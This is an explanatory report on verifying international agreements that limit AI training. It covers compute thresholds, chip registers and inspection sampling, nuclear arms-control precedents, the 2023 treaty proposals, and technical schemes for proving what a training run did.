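# Verification of International AI Agreements: How a Missing Piece of AI Treaty Plans Was Noticed, and How Much of It Now Exists

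## What is verification of an AI agreement, and when is a problem unowned?

Verification of an AI agreement means the methods one party uses to check whether another is keeping it. The parties are usually states, and the agreements would limit how they, or the companies on their territory, build and use advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for wanting verification, which is that a state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, so it may refuse to hold back if it cannot trust them to do the same. An agreement's prospects can therefore depend on its verifiability, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, defines as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying.

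Take a simple agreement. Two states, A and B, promise that neither will carry out a training run above a set number of FLOP.

### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights. Specialized chips process large amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time, often for months, exchanging results with one another as they go. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both training and inference need compute, meaning processing power, which in practice comes from these chips. A data center is a building that houses the chips with their power supply, cooling and network cables, and it can be used for training one month and inference the next.

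One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. Suppose a data center holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but running at 40 percent of that speed in practice. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million operations, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If A and B have set their limit at 10^26 FLOP, this run is legal, but training the same model on the same chips for 300 days would exceed it. These figures are invented, but to check a real run B would also have to find out how many chips A has, how fast they run, for how long, and whether they were training one model all that time.

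The two states also have to agree on which compute to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes the standard method, which adds the compute used in pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) to that used in post-training (the later adjustments). Pre-training once made up 90 to 99 percent of the total. Developers now also spend compute on generating artificial training data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and the rules often leave this compute out. A treaty that ignored it would make disputes likely. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, trace many early compliance disputes between Washington and Moscow to vague or ambiguous treaty language.

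### Monitoring, enforcement and model testing

Arms control specialists use the word "verification" more narrowly than most people do. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft reserves "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political-level judgment of whether a party is complying, though he concedes that popular usage calls both "verification". Most writers on AI follow the popular usage, as do the sections below. Enforcement is separate and consists of rewards for compliance and penalties for breach. When B counts the chips in A's data center, B is monitoring. If B concludes from the count that A has exceeded the limit, B is verifying in the strict sense. If B then imposes sanctions or starts a large training run of its own, B is enforcing.

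A Cold War case shows how far apart these can be. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. Nobody disputed that the radar existed, but the Soviet Union maintained that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States judged it a violation, raised it in the treaty's joint commission in 1983 and published the finding in 1984, although Podvig and Woolf note that the radar's military significance was questionable. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. By contrast, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly in 2003, but neither body had acted on it when Ifft wrote in the mid-2000s.

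Verification also differs from the safety testing of models, which people in the field call evaluation. An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. B doesn't need to know this to verify a FLOP limit. But if an agreement barred models from sale until they passed certain tests, B would need both a good test and proof that A had run it on the right model. Baker and colleagues point out that even with perfect tests, one might be unable to run them confidentially or might not know about a hidden model that should take them. Current tests are far from perfect, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes the science of evaluations in its *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms as still in its early stages, with capabilities outpacing the evaluators.

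A verified limit may also fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose A and B chose 10^26 FLOP because they feared what larger models could do. If developers then learned to get the same abilities from half the compute, both states could comply and still face the danger they wanted to prevent. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that serve a policy aim as an open problem, separate from verification.

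### What each state must learn, and what it wants to hide

The literature calls the party being examined the prover and the party examining it the verifier. In the example, each state is both. Suppose A, as prover, declares its large data centers and the work they have done. B must then establish three things: that the training runs A reported were as small as A says, that the chips in the declared data centers did no other work that A left out, and that A has no undeclared chips, in a hidden data center or scattered over many small sites, on which it could carry out a forbidden run. This is the framework of Baker and colleagues, simplified to fit a FLOP limit. They warn that a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the whole arrangement is roughly as good as its weakest part. Strict accounting at declared data centers therefore does little good if nobody is looking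 for undeclared ones.

Podvig and Woolf write that no treaty has a perfect verification regime. From the 1970s on, American and Soviet negotiators aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator under President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that such violations would be detected in time. By that standard, B could tolerate missing an overrun of 2 percent, but it would need to detect a run ten times the limit before A put the resulting model to use.

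But there is much that A does not want B to see. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A data center also holds the developer's algorithms, its training data and its users' private data. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that even a data center's location and capacity can reveal something of strategic value. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem, which is much older than AI, is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their account, monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure others that it is complying, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's own security.

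Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* how negotiations over a nuclear test ban ran into this problem in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, and an inspector might also be a spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismologists' estimates. The two sides had other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A and B would face similar haggling over visits to data centers. Daley expects AI to make it harder in one respect, because better analysis of the same records reveals both more cheating and more secrets.

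### Why compute is the usual thing to check

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. Nearly all proposals for verification concentrate on the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, explains the technical reasons. Advanced models need compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large buildings that are hard to hide. An outsider can count the chips and measure their speed. A government can also withhold chips, which it cannot easily do with data or algorithms because anyone can copy those.

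The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on a small number of firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the Board. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of one verification proposal, explains that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the patterns on leading-edge chips. If A and B could obtain these firms' records, they would have a starting figure for how many chips each should be able to account for.

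Smugglers can divert chips before anyone registers them, and a developer in A can rent a data center in a third country, so an agreement between two states would need help from others that host chips. Small quantities of chips could also go undetected. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers. A FLOP limit suits this kind of checking if A and B set it high enough that only an industrial-scale effort could exceed it.

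### Two nuclear models

Writers on AI verification borrow heavily from nuclear experience, often from two different parts of it at once. Panda and McKeon, two nuclear policy specialists, distinguish the two parts in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), which offers advice to AI researchers.

The IAEA runs a system of safeguards on civilian nuclear programs to detect, in good time, whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material that could go into weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency uses three sources of information. The state reports what it has, including itemized lists of the material at each facility. Inspectors collect their own data on site. Analysts add trade records, news reports, scientific papers and whatever other governments volunteer. The agency compares the three sources and draws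 a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. The IAEA is a standing international body, and the industry it monitors inside each country is legal and expected to continue.

The other is the checking that parties to an arms control treaty do on each other. Panda and McKeon stress that it has no general form. It can be very intrusive. Under past agreements, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. It can also be entirely remote, like the worldwide network of sensors used to detect nuclear tests. In the treaties between Washington and Moscow, as Podvig and Woolf recount, no central organization collected the data or settled disputes. Each side monitored the other with its national technical means (satellites and other remote sensors that need no cooperation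 from the other side), and later also through data exchanges and on-site inspections. Each then decided for itself whether the other was complying and took any doubts to a joint commission.

The agreement between A and B belongs with arms control, since two rivals are limiting themselves and neither would readily let an outsider judge compliance. But they mostly have to count commercial chips doing lawful work, which looks much more like monitoring a civilian nuclear program. This is probably why writers drift between the two models, and some mixture may be unavoidable. Daley's worked case of a US-China agreement on large training runs has a jointly controlled secretariat that compares records of chip use with inventories, which is close to what the IAEA does, but within a bargain between two parties. The choice of model still matters because it determines who does the work. Safeguards need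 an international agency with staff and a budget, while arms control checks need two governments, each with its own experts and instruments.

### When a problem has no owner

Somebody also has to invent and test the methods before any agency or government can use them. A useful term for problems that nobody has taken on comes from outside AI. In *There should be 'general managers' for more of the world's important problems*, Ransohoff calls a problem "orphaned" when no identifiable person or organization considers itself responsible for delivering the whole outcome, though many people may talk about it or work on parts of it. This report uses "unowned" to mean the same thing. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop in Berkeley, has applied Ransohoff's word to AI verification.

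She tests whether a problem is owned by asking whether someone excellent believes it is their responsibility to solve it, and whether you believe they can. She gives three reasons why the answer is so often no. Some problems are almost invisible because everyone is used to them, such as the two to four respiratory infections that most healthy people catch each year. Others do not look like a matter for philanthropy, such as making every new building in San Francisco both functional and beautiful. And some are so obviously important that everyone assumes somebody else must be dealing with them, which psychologists call the bystander effect. She puts building a market for carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air) in this last group.

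Ransohoff is not a neutral observer, because one of her four examples of good ownership is Frontier, a fund she helped found inside the payments company Stripe to buy carbon removal. She also admires the other three, and she does not look at problems that stayed unsolved despite having a devoted owner. The essay is therefore weak evidence that owners solve problems, but its way of describing who is responsible for what does not depend on that claim.

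For the history of AI verification a plain yes or no is too coarse, and it helps to distinguish four states.

A problem can be *unnoticed*: hardly anyone has registered it as a problem, as with the common cold.

A problem can be *noticed but unworked*, meaning that people have named it, perhaps officially, but little has followed. The nearest of Ransohoff's cases is smallpox between 1959, when the World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradicating it, and 1966, when the organization hired the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson to run the program. A vaccine had existed for well over a century, but there was no serious funding or workable plan. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

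A problem can be *worked on in parts without an owner*. According to Dahl in *Nan Ransohoff on The Future of Philanthropy*, Ransohoff spent three weeks calling people in carbon removal and found many working on it but nobody who felt responsible for the result. Outsiders can easily mistake such a field for a healthy one because it has papers, conferences and grants. Whether a problem is unowned can also be disputed. Ransohoff's own essay credits another group, Carbon180, with taking on much the same mandate from very early on.

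Finally, a problem can be *owned but short of capacity*. Frontier started in 2022 with a commitment to buy $1 billion of carbon removal, when the world had spent about $30 million on it in total. Its stated mission is to help remove roughly a trillion tons over a century. At $100 a ton, that would cost about $1 trillion each year, a thousand times the entire original commitment. The answer to the first half of Ransohoff's question is therefore yes, while the second half remains open.

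Verification fits this scheme, except that whoever owns the technical problem may be unable to solve the larger one alone. A laboratory or a nonprofit can take responsibility for developing a way to count A's FLOP, and can succeed, but only governments can agree to let inspectors into A's data centers.

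## Did early AI treaty proposals assume verification that nobody was designing?

Between March and August 2023, four prominent documents called for a halt to the training of the most advanced AI or for an international body to oversee it. All four needed some way to check compliance, but they differed widely in how much they took for granted. A few people had been working on verification before the first of the four appeared.

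### Four proposals from 2023

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not suggest how anyone could verify it or who should try. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but they did not suggest how to verify that either.

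Even deciding what to check would have been difficult. The letter set the limit by a model's power, which nobody can measure until the model exists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* put the limit at models "larger than GPT-4". An inspector could at least ask about size in advance, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so an outsider had nothing to compare a new model with. The Institute also described its call as addressing "a very small pool of actors". A verifier would have had only a few companies to watch, but would still not have known what those companies were running in their data centers.

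In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. This international authority would cover any project above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely they were used. The essay is fairly clear about who would do the checking, but it has only one sentence on how, which says that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that the idea was workable. The three expected companies to adopt parts of such a regime voluntarily and countries to follow, but they gave nobody the job of working out what those parts were.

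If state B tracked state A's compute and energy use, it would learn roughly how many chips A was running and how hard, but not whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's leaders also suggested an agreement to cap the annual growth of frontier capability, which would require a reliable measure of capability as well.

Later in the same essay they argued against trying to stop superintelligence, on the grounds that this would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. They treated a ban as harder to police than a threshold because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, so a ban would eventually have to cover a great many small projects. They did not explain how their authority would cope with the fact that falling costs also weaken a fixed compute threshold.

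Ho, Barnhart and colleagues were more guarded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023). The team, which included Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They described an organization that would set international safety standards and might also monitor compliance, and they arranged the monitoring options by how intrusive they were. Under the least intrusive option, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, perhaps by registering training runs. A somewhat more intrusive body would examine whether each country had adopted good rules and was enforcing them, as the international organizations for civil aviation and shipping do. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would look for large data centers and visit them, an approach the team compared in part to IAEA safeguards. They expected agreement to become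 harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

This team did not assume that verification would work. They warned that states might stay out of an AI arms control treaty because they feared that others would cheat secretly or that inspections could expose their own secrets. They hoped that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, would allow close inspection of large training runs without revealing secrets, but they did not describe how. They noted that verification had been contentious in the chemical weapons negotiations and that the attempt to negotiate it for biological weapons had failed. They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". One of their tables lists the international efforts already under way on each task of AI governance. It names the OECD and others under building consensus and standards bodies under setting norms, but nothing under monitoring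 compliance.

Robert Trager helped write that paper and led another, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in August. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Each country would regulate its own AI developers, and the organization would judge whether the country met international standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the international body that sets rules against money laundering. Trager and colleagues preferred it to an IAEA-style inspectorate partly because countries with leading laboratories would worry less about losing industrial secrets if only their own officials dealt with the firms.

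This design avoids much of the verification problem, but it applies only to civilian AI. Trager and colleagues define that as everything except AI built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A could therefore do a very large training run under its defense ministry without breaking the rules. For civilian runs, B would have to rely on A's regulator, which might share A's interest in getting ahead. Aviation is an easier case, because a lax regulator there endangers its own country's passengers first.

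Trager and colleagues acknowledged that even people calling for international governance seemed to have "only nascent ideas" about what would be feasible. They recommended exploring a registry of who owns which AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip, that future regimes could build on. Their timetable for the institution was much more definite, with governments agreeing on its structure within six months of a global summit.

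### Work before 2023

Papers older than any of these proposals count against the claim that nobody was designing verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the start of the field to a paper published a month before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has some interest in giving the field a respectable history, but its description fits a real paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Miles Brundage and many colleagues published in April 2020.

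Brundage and colleagues examined ten ways to make claims about AI systems checkable, including outside audits, secure hardware and precise measurement of the compute a project uses. They mostly had in mind a developer that wanted customers, regulators or the public to believe its claims, and so had good reason to help its verifier. A state that is secretly exceeding a limit has good reason to deceive its verifier, and has an intelligence service to help. Methods good enough for an honest company may therefore fail between states, and the 2020 paper left that harder case largely open.

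In *AI Verification*, a 2021 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Matthew Mittelsteadt observed that many states and organizations had called for arms control on AI, but few had discussed the technical details of checking compliance. He identified this gap two years before the pause letter, by starting from the treaties people were asking for and working out what they would need. The report proposed mechanisms for inspections and continuous checks. However, it covered AI in military systems, so an inspector would examine a weapon or the software inside it, which is a different task from measuring how much compute a commercial data center has used to train a model.

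A year later, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, at the Center for a New American Security, asked which kinds of AI arms control might succeed. They drew on the long history of attempts to ban or restrict weapons, and considered the ability to verify compliance as one of several conditions for success. They focused more on feasibility than on designing a verification system. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) cites their report among several studies that had looked to nuclear arms control for lessons about AI, but found none that closely examined how nuclear verification had worked.

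### What the nuclear comparison exposed

Mauricio Baker, who later led *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out to provide that examination in a long study published in April 2023, a month before the essay by OpenAI's leaders. Baker had done most of the research as a paid contractor for OpenAI's Policy Research Team. Baker thanks Jade Leung for guidance throughout, and the OpenAI essay's acknowledgements include both Leung and Brundage. The essay has only one sentence on verification and does not mention the study.

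Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreements: those that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest widely adopted verification system had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors did fail, and one of those failures is closely relevant to the idea of an unowned problem. The standard safeguards agreements of the early 1970s let the IAEA check a state's declared nuclear sites but gave it very little power to look for secret ones. One explanation from historians and officials is that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, though Baker notes that these experts seldom provide much evidence for this. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons, in buildings next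 to ones that inspectors had been visiting.

Much of what is used to verify nuclear agreements would also work for AI chips. As an illustration, Baker sketched a system in which states register every advanced AI chip and its location, and inspectors confirm the registered locations. States have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. When American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under the New START treaty, the host country covered the warheads with a soft material that hid their design.

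Baker also estimated how much inspection the register would need, adapting an equation from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Suppose that A has registered N chips and has secretly moved M of them elsewhere. An inspector from B picks a serial number at random and asks to see the chip. The chance that this check finds nothing wrong is 1 − M/N. The chance that n independent checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − M/N)^n. If B wants to discover the diversion with probability p, the number of checks it needs is

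n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Baker's own example is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes 2.5 billion chips in the world, of which a cheat needs between 10,000 and 100,000 for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually. The IAEA verifies about 25,000 tamper-proof seals a year and, on Baker's rough estimate, examines another 140,000 items when it takes inventories. In 2022 it had about $150 million for all its verification work. Baker warns that the approximations are extremely rough, but they suggest that counting chips would not be ruinously expensive.

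The calculation works only for registered chips. To find the others, Baker proposed monitoring chip factories and their suppliers, searching for hidden data centers by satellite, and letting inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice. Even a complete register would not show what the chips were computing, which nuclear inspectors have never had to establish. Enriching uranium to weapons grade also scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI.

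The comparison was useful mainly because it showed where the nuclear precedents stop applying. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training were no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed, provided that people first made two preparations. They would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what AI hardware had done without exposing private data. They would also have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system with enough legal authority to grow. Baker called these "tall orders". For the hardware, Baker relied on Shavit's technical proposal, which was already public when Baker's study appeared.

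Baker does not estimate how many years the preparations would take, but the history of nuclear verification gives little reason to expect them to be quick. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors. They expanded to all declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s, and the agency gained broad powers to investigate undeclared ones only in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The organization responsible for the nuclear test ban had been building its worldwide sensor network for more than twenty years when Baker wrote. AI verification need not take as long, since a lack of political will also delayed the nuclear systems. But the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would almost certainly have ended before anyone was ready to verify it.

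### From Venice to Berkeley

In September 2024, Bengio and two other winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, met governance specialists in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the host organization's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the three-day meeting focused mainly on how to enforce "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross. Tsinghua University, where participant Xue Lan is a professor, lists verification among the session topics. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists called on states to encourage independent research on verification. They also called for emergency preparations and a framework for assuring that AI systems are safe.

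Like Mittelsteadt, the participants had worked backward. They began with limits they wanted the world to respect, asked how anyone could enforce them, and identified research that was still needed. They used "verification" broadly, to include checking developers' claims about the safety of their own systems, so a researcher who answered their call might work on model audits and never on the problem of A and B. Still, no earlier work on the subject had included a joint request from prominent Chinese and Western scientists.

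Another group of researchers published a survey of ten verification methods in the same year. In presenting it, they wrote that if governments became more worried about AI, there might be only a short period in which leaders would seriously consider ambitious agreements. Officials would then immediately ask whether anyone could verify compliance and how a state might cheat. A method that takes five years to develop would come too late if work on it started only then. The group knew of at least two other teams preparing reports on verification, so by 2024 at least three teams were working on the subject, all of them writing reports.

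The Future of Life Institute, which had demanded a verifiable pause in its letter without explaining how to verify one, later initiated a workshop on treaty verification in Berkeley. About 40 people attended, some independently and others from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. By April 2026 one of them had published *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which describes the workshop as the first of its kind. Over two days the participants mostly agreed on what a first working system should contain, and some began planning small demonstrations with parts anyone can buy.

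The author came to call verification an orphaned problem, in Ransohoff's sense, by looking at who was working on it, rather than through Baker's comparison or the backward reasoning in Venice. According to the author, the field had lacked people meeting, agreeing on the next steps and deciding "who does what". It was still tiny and short of both talent and money. In mainland China, a community working on verification for AI treaties was "essentially nonexistent", despite the Chinese signatures on the Venice statement. The author was recruiting, and ended by asking engineers, diplomats and funders to get in touch, so the account probably emphasizes the shortage. But the attendance figure is hard to dismiss as exaggeration. Of the nine participants named in a forum version of the account, two attended in a personal capacity, which suggests that even some of the people in the room did not have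 verification as their job.

More people were working on verification by then. On May 17, 2026, two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop alongside a major computer security conference, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) puts attendance at more than 100 researchers and engineers. They discussed how to produce evidence about AI systems for many purposes, including confidential testing by outsiders and assurance for business customers. International coordination was one of the longer-term questions. Not all of the attendees were designing treaty verification, but some of the tools they discussed could also be used for it.

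### Which years the claim fits

People have been designing verification for AI agreements since 2020. Brundage and colleagues published three years before the pause letter and Mittelsteadt two years before it, and both Baker's study and Shavit's proposal were available by the time OpenAI's leaders proposed their version of the IAEA. But before 2023 there seems to have been no detailed published method for checking how much compute a rival state had used to train a model, as a FLOP limit requires. From 2020 to 2022, people had noticed that problem but done almost no work on it.

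Only half of the 2023 proposals assumed verification. The pause letter's signatories and OpenAI's leaders asked for limits or inspections without saying much about how the checking would work. Ho and colleagues doubted that verification would be possible between great powers, and Trager and colleagues designed their institution to need less of it.

Verification seems to have received thin treatment in 2023 because some people were designing institutions while others were designing technical checks, and nobody was responsible for making the two fit together. Ignorance is not a good explanation, because a few of the same people were involved in both. Brundage led the 2020 paper, co-wrote the one by Ho and colleagues, and advised on the OpenAI essay or was at least thanked in it. Trager contributed to two of the four proposals. Bengio signed the letter, worked with Ho and went to Venice. Parts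 of the verification work were under way, but nobody was in charge of the whole from the spring of 2023 until at least the Berkeley workshop. When a reader of the workshop account asked whether the ideal next step was for someone to found a startup to supply the technology, the author replied that it would be great if there were one.

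## How did the first detailed proposal verify a training run?

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had presented a year earlier, and Shavit asked how a government could catch someone breaking the rules by training a model on that scale. The method had to work between rival states as well as within one country, leave consumer devices unaffected, and keep developers' models, data and settings confidential.

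Shavit proposed that each chip store a little evidence of what it had been doing, and that B later examine a few of A's chips chosen at random. This would be less intrusive than trying to watch the chips all year round.

### From one chip to a training run

Every AI chip runs firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Under the scheme, the firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. It then computes a hash of the snapshot and either stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, according to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. B can therefore hold a hash of A's weights without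 learning anything useful about A's model.

Meanwhile, A's developers keep a transcript of each training run. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save at intervals.

When B's inspectors read the hashes from a chip, A must name the declared run each hash came from and produce weights that give the same hash. (In a large run each chip holds only a slice of the model, so A must also show which slice.) If A cannot do this, the chip has done undeclared work. If A can, B uses the transcript to check the run against the limit. For an ordinary language model, the training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it took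 about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, well under A and B's limit of 10^26.

Unregistered chips would never appear in B's sample, so the last part of the scheme is to monitor the supply chain to prevent anyone from collecting a large number of them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the relevant generations.

The scheme works only if training an advanced model takes so many specialized chips that B can safely ignore ordinary computers, and if the factories that make those chips are few enough to watch. The firmware must keep recording accurately even though A owns the chips and can take them apart. Each run must have a transcript that describes it completely, which is easiest if developers train one large model on a fixed body of data from start to finish. The two states must also find somewhere to check transcripts without exposing A's secrets.

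Shavit presented some of these conditions as research problems. Nobody had built firmware that could protect its records from an owner determined to falsify them. There was also no secure and efficient way to tell a true transcript from an invented one. Shavit defined this problem and named it "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", but did not solve it. The ideal tool for confidentiality would have been a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster of computers to do the checking, which would require somebody to build a cluster that both sides trusted.

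### How many chips B has to inspect

Baker adapted the equation for missing chips from the one Shavit used for hidden runs. If such a run uses a share p of all A's chips, and B inspects n chips chosen at random, B finds at least one of the run's chips with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the run uses 1 percent of A's chips and B inspects 300 of them, the chance of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so B has about a 95 percent chance of catching it. The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so the chance is the same whether A has a hundred thousand or ten million, as long as the run uses 1 percent of them. If the run uses a smaller share, 300 inspections are much less likely to catch it.

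| Share of A's chips in the hidden run | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small shares, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p inspections, so a run one-tenth the size takes ten times the work.

But A cannot make the share as small as it likes, because a run above the limit needs a certain amount of compute. The chips in the first section's example can do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that. About 7,900 of them would need a year to perform 10^26 operations. If A has a million chips, that is 0.8 percent of them, and B needs about 380 inspections for a 95 percent chance of catching the run. If A wants to finish in 90 days, it needs about 32,000 chips, and B needs only 92 inspections for the same chance. A slower run is therefore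 harder to catch, but A has to wait longer for the model. The level of the limit matters more. If A and B had set it at 10^25 FLOP, a year-long violation would occupy only 0.08 percent of the chips, and B would need about 3,800 inspections.

The formula also assumes that inspecting a chip used in the hidden run always finds evidence of the run. If snapshots were so infrequent that only half of those chips had recorded anything incriminating, the share that B could detect would halve and the number of inspections needed would double.

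### Is the transcript genuine?

A matching hash proves little if A made up the transcript. Shavit therefore built on a method from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was devised for commercial disputes. The method was meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. It was also meant to let a developer who used other people's computers for training check that the work had been done properly.

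Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each using one batch of data. In proof-of-learning, the prover records the weights at intervals, along with the data in each batch. The verifier loads one set of recorded weights, repeats the steps that supposedly followed, and compares the result with the next recorded set. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only some intervals and accepts less certainty.

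The recorded and repeated weights never match exactly, even when the prover is honest, because chips round off numbers, and different chips (or the same chip on another day) may add them in a different order. The verifier therefore has to check whether the gap between the two sets of weights is small compared with how far the weights moved during the interval. The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept honest records but narrow enough to reject forged ones.

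Jia and colleagues argued that constructing a convincing training history from a finished model takes at least as much computation as training the model. This is a good defense against a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but a much weaker one against A, which has already trained the model, knows the true history, and might be willing to pay for the computation twice to hide it. Other researchers found ways to fool the early schemes. Later designers concluded that verifiers should restrict how a run may begin and combine several tests, because a record could look consistent and still be false.

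### Proof of training data

A few months later, Shavit returned to the problem with two researchers in Toronto. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) sought a way for a developer to convince a verifier of exactly which data had produced a given set of weights. They set a stricter standard than proof-of-learning, requiring the verifier to catch a dishonest developer who could use any feasible amount of compute to support a false claim.

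One of the easiest lies for a developer is to declare already trained weights as the starting point of training. Choi and colleagues prevent this by requiring the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data, which are both normally random, from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data completely changes both, so the developer cannot choose a convenient starting point. It also cannot design data to push the weights in a particular direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when each item comes up.

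They also found a cheap way to detect invented checkpoints. A model briefly does better on text it has just learned from than on similar text it has never seen. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and for a piece of training data d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on text held back from training − loss on d

On average, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, then slowly decline. If A invented the checkpoint, the jump will be missing.

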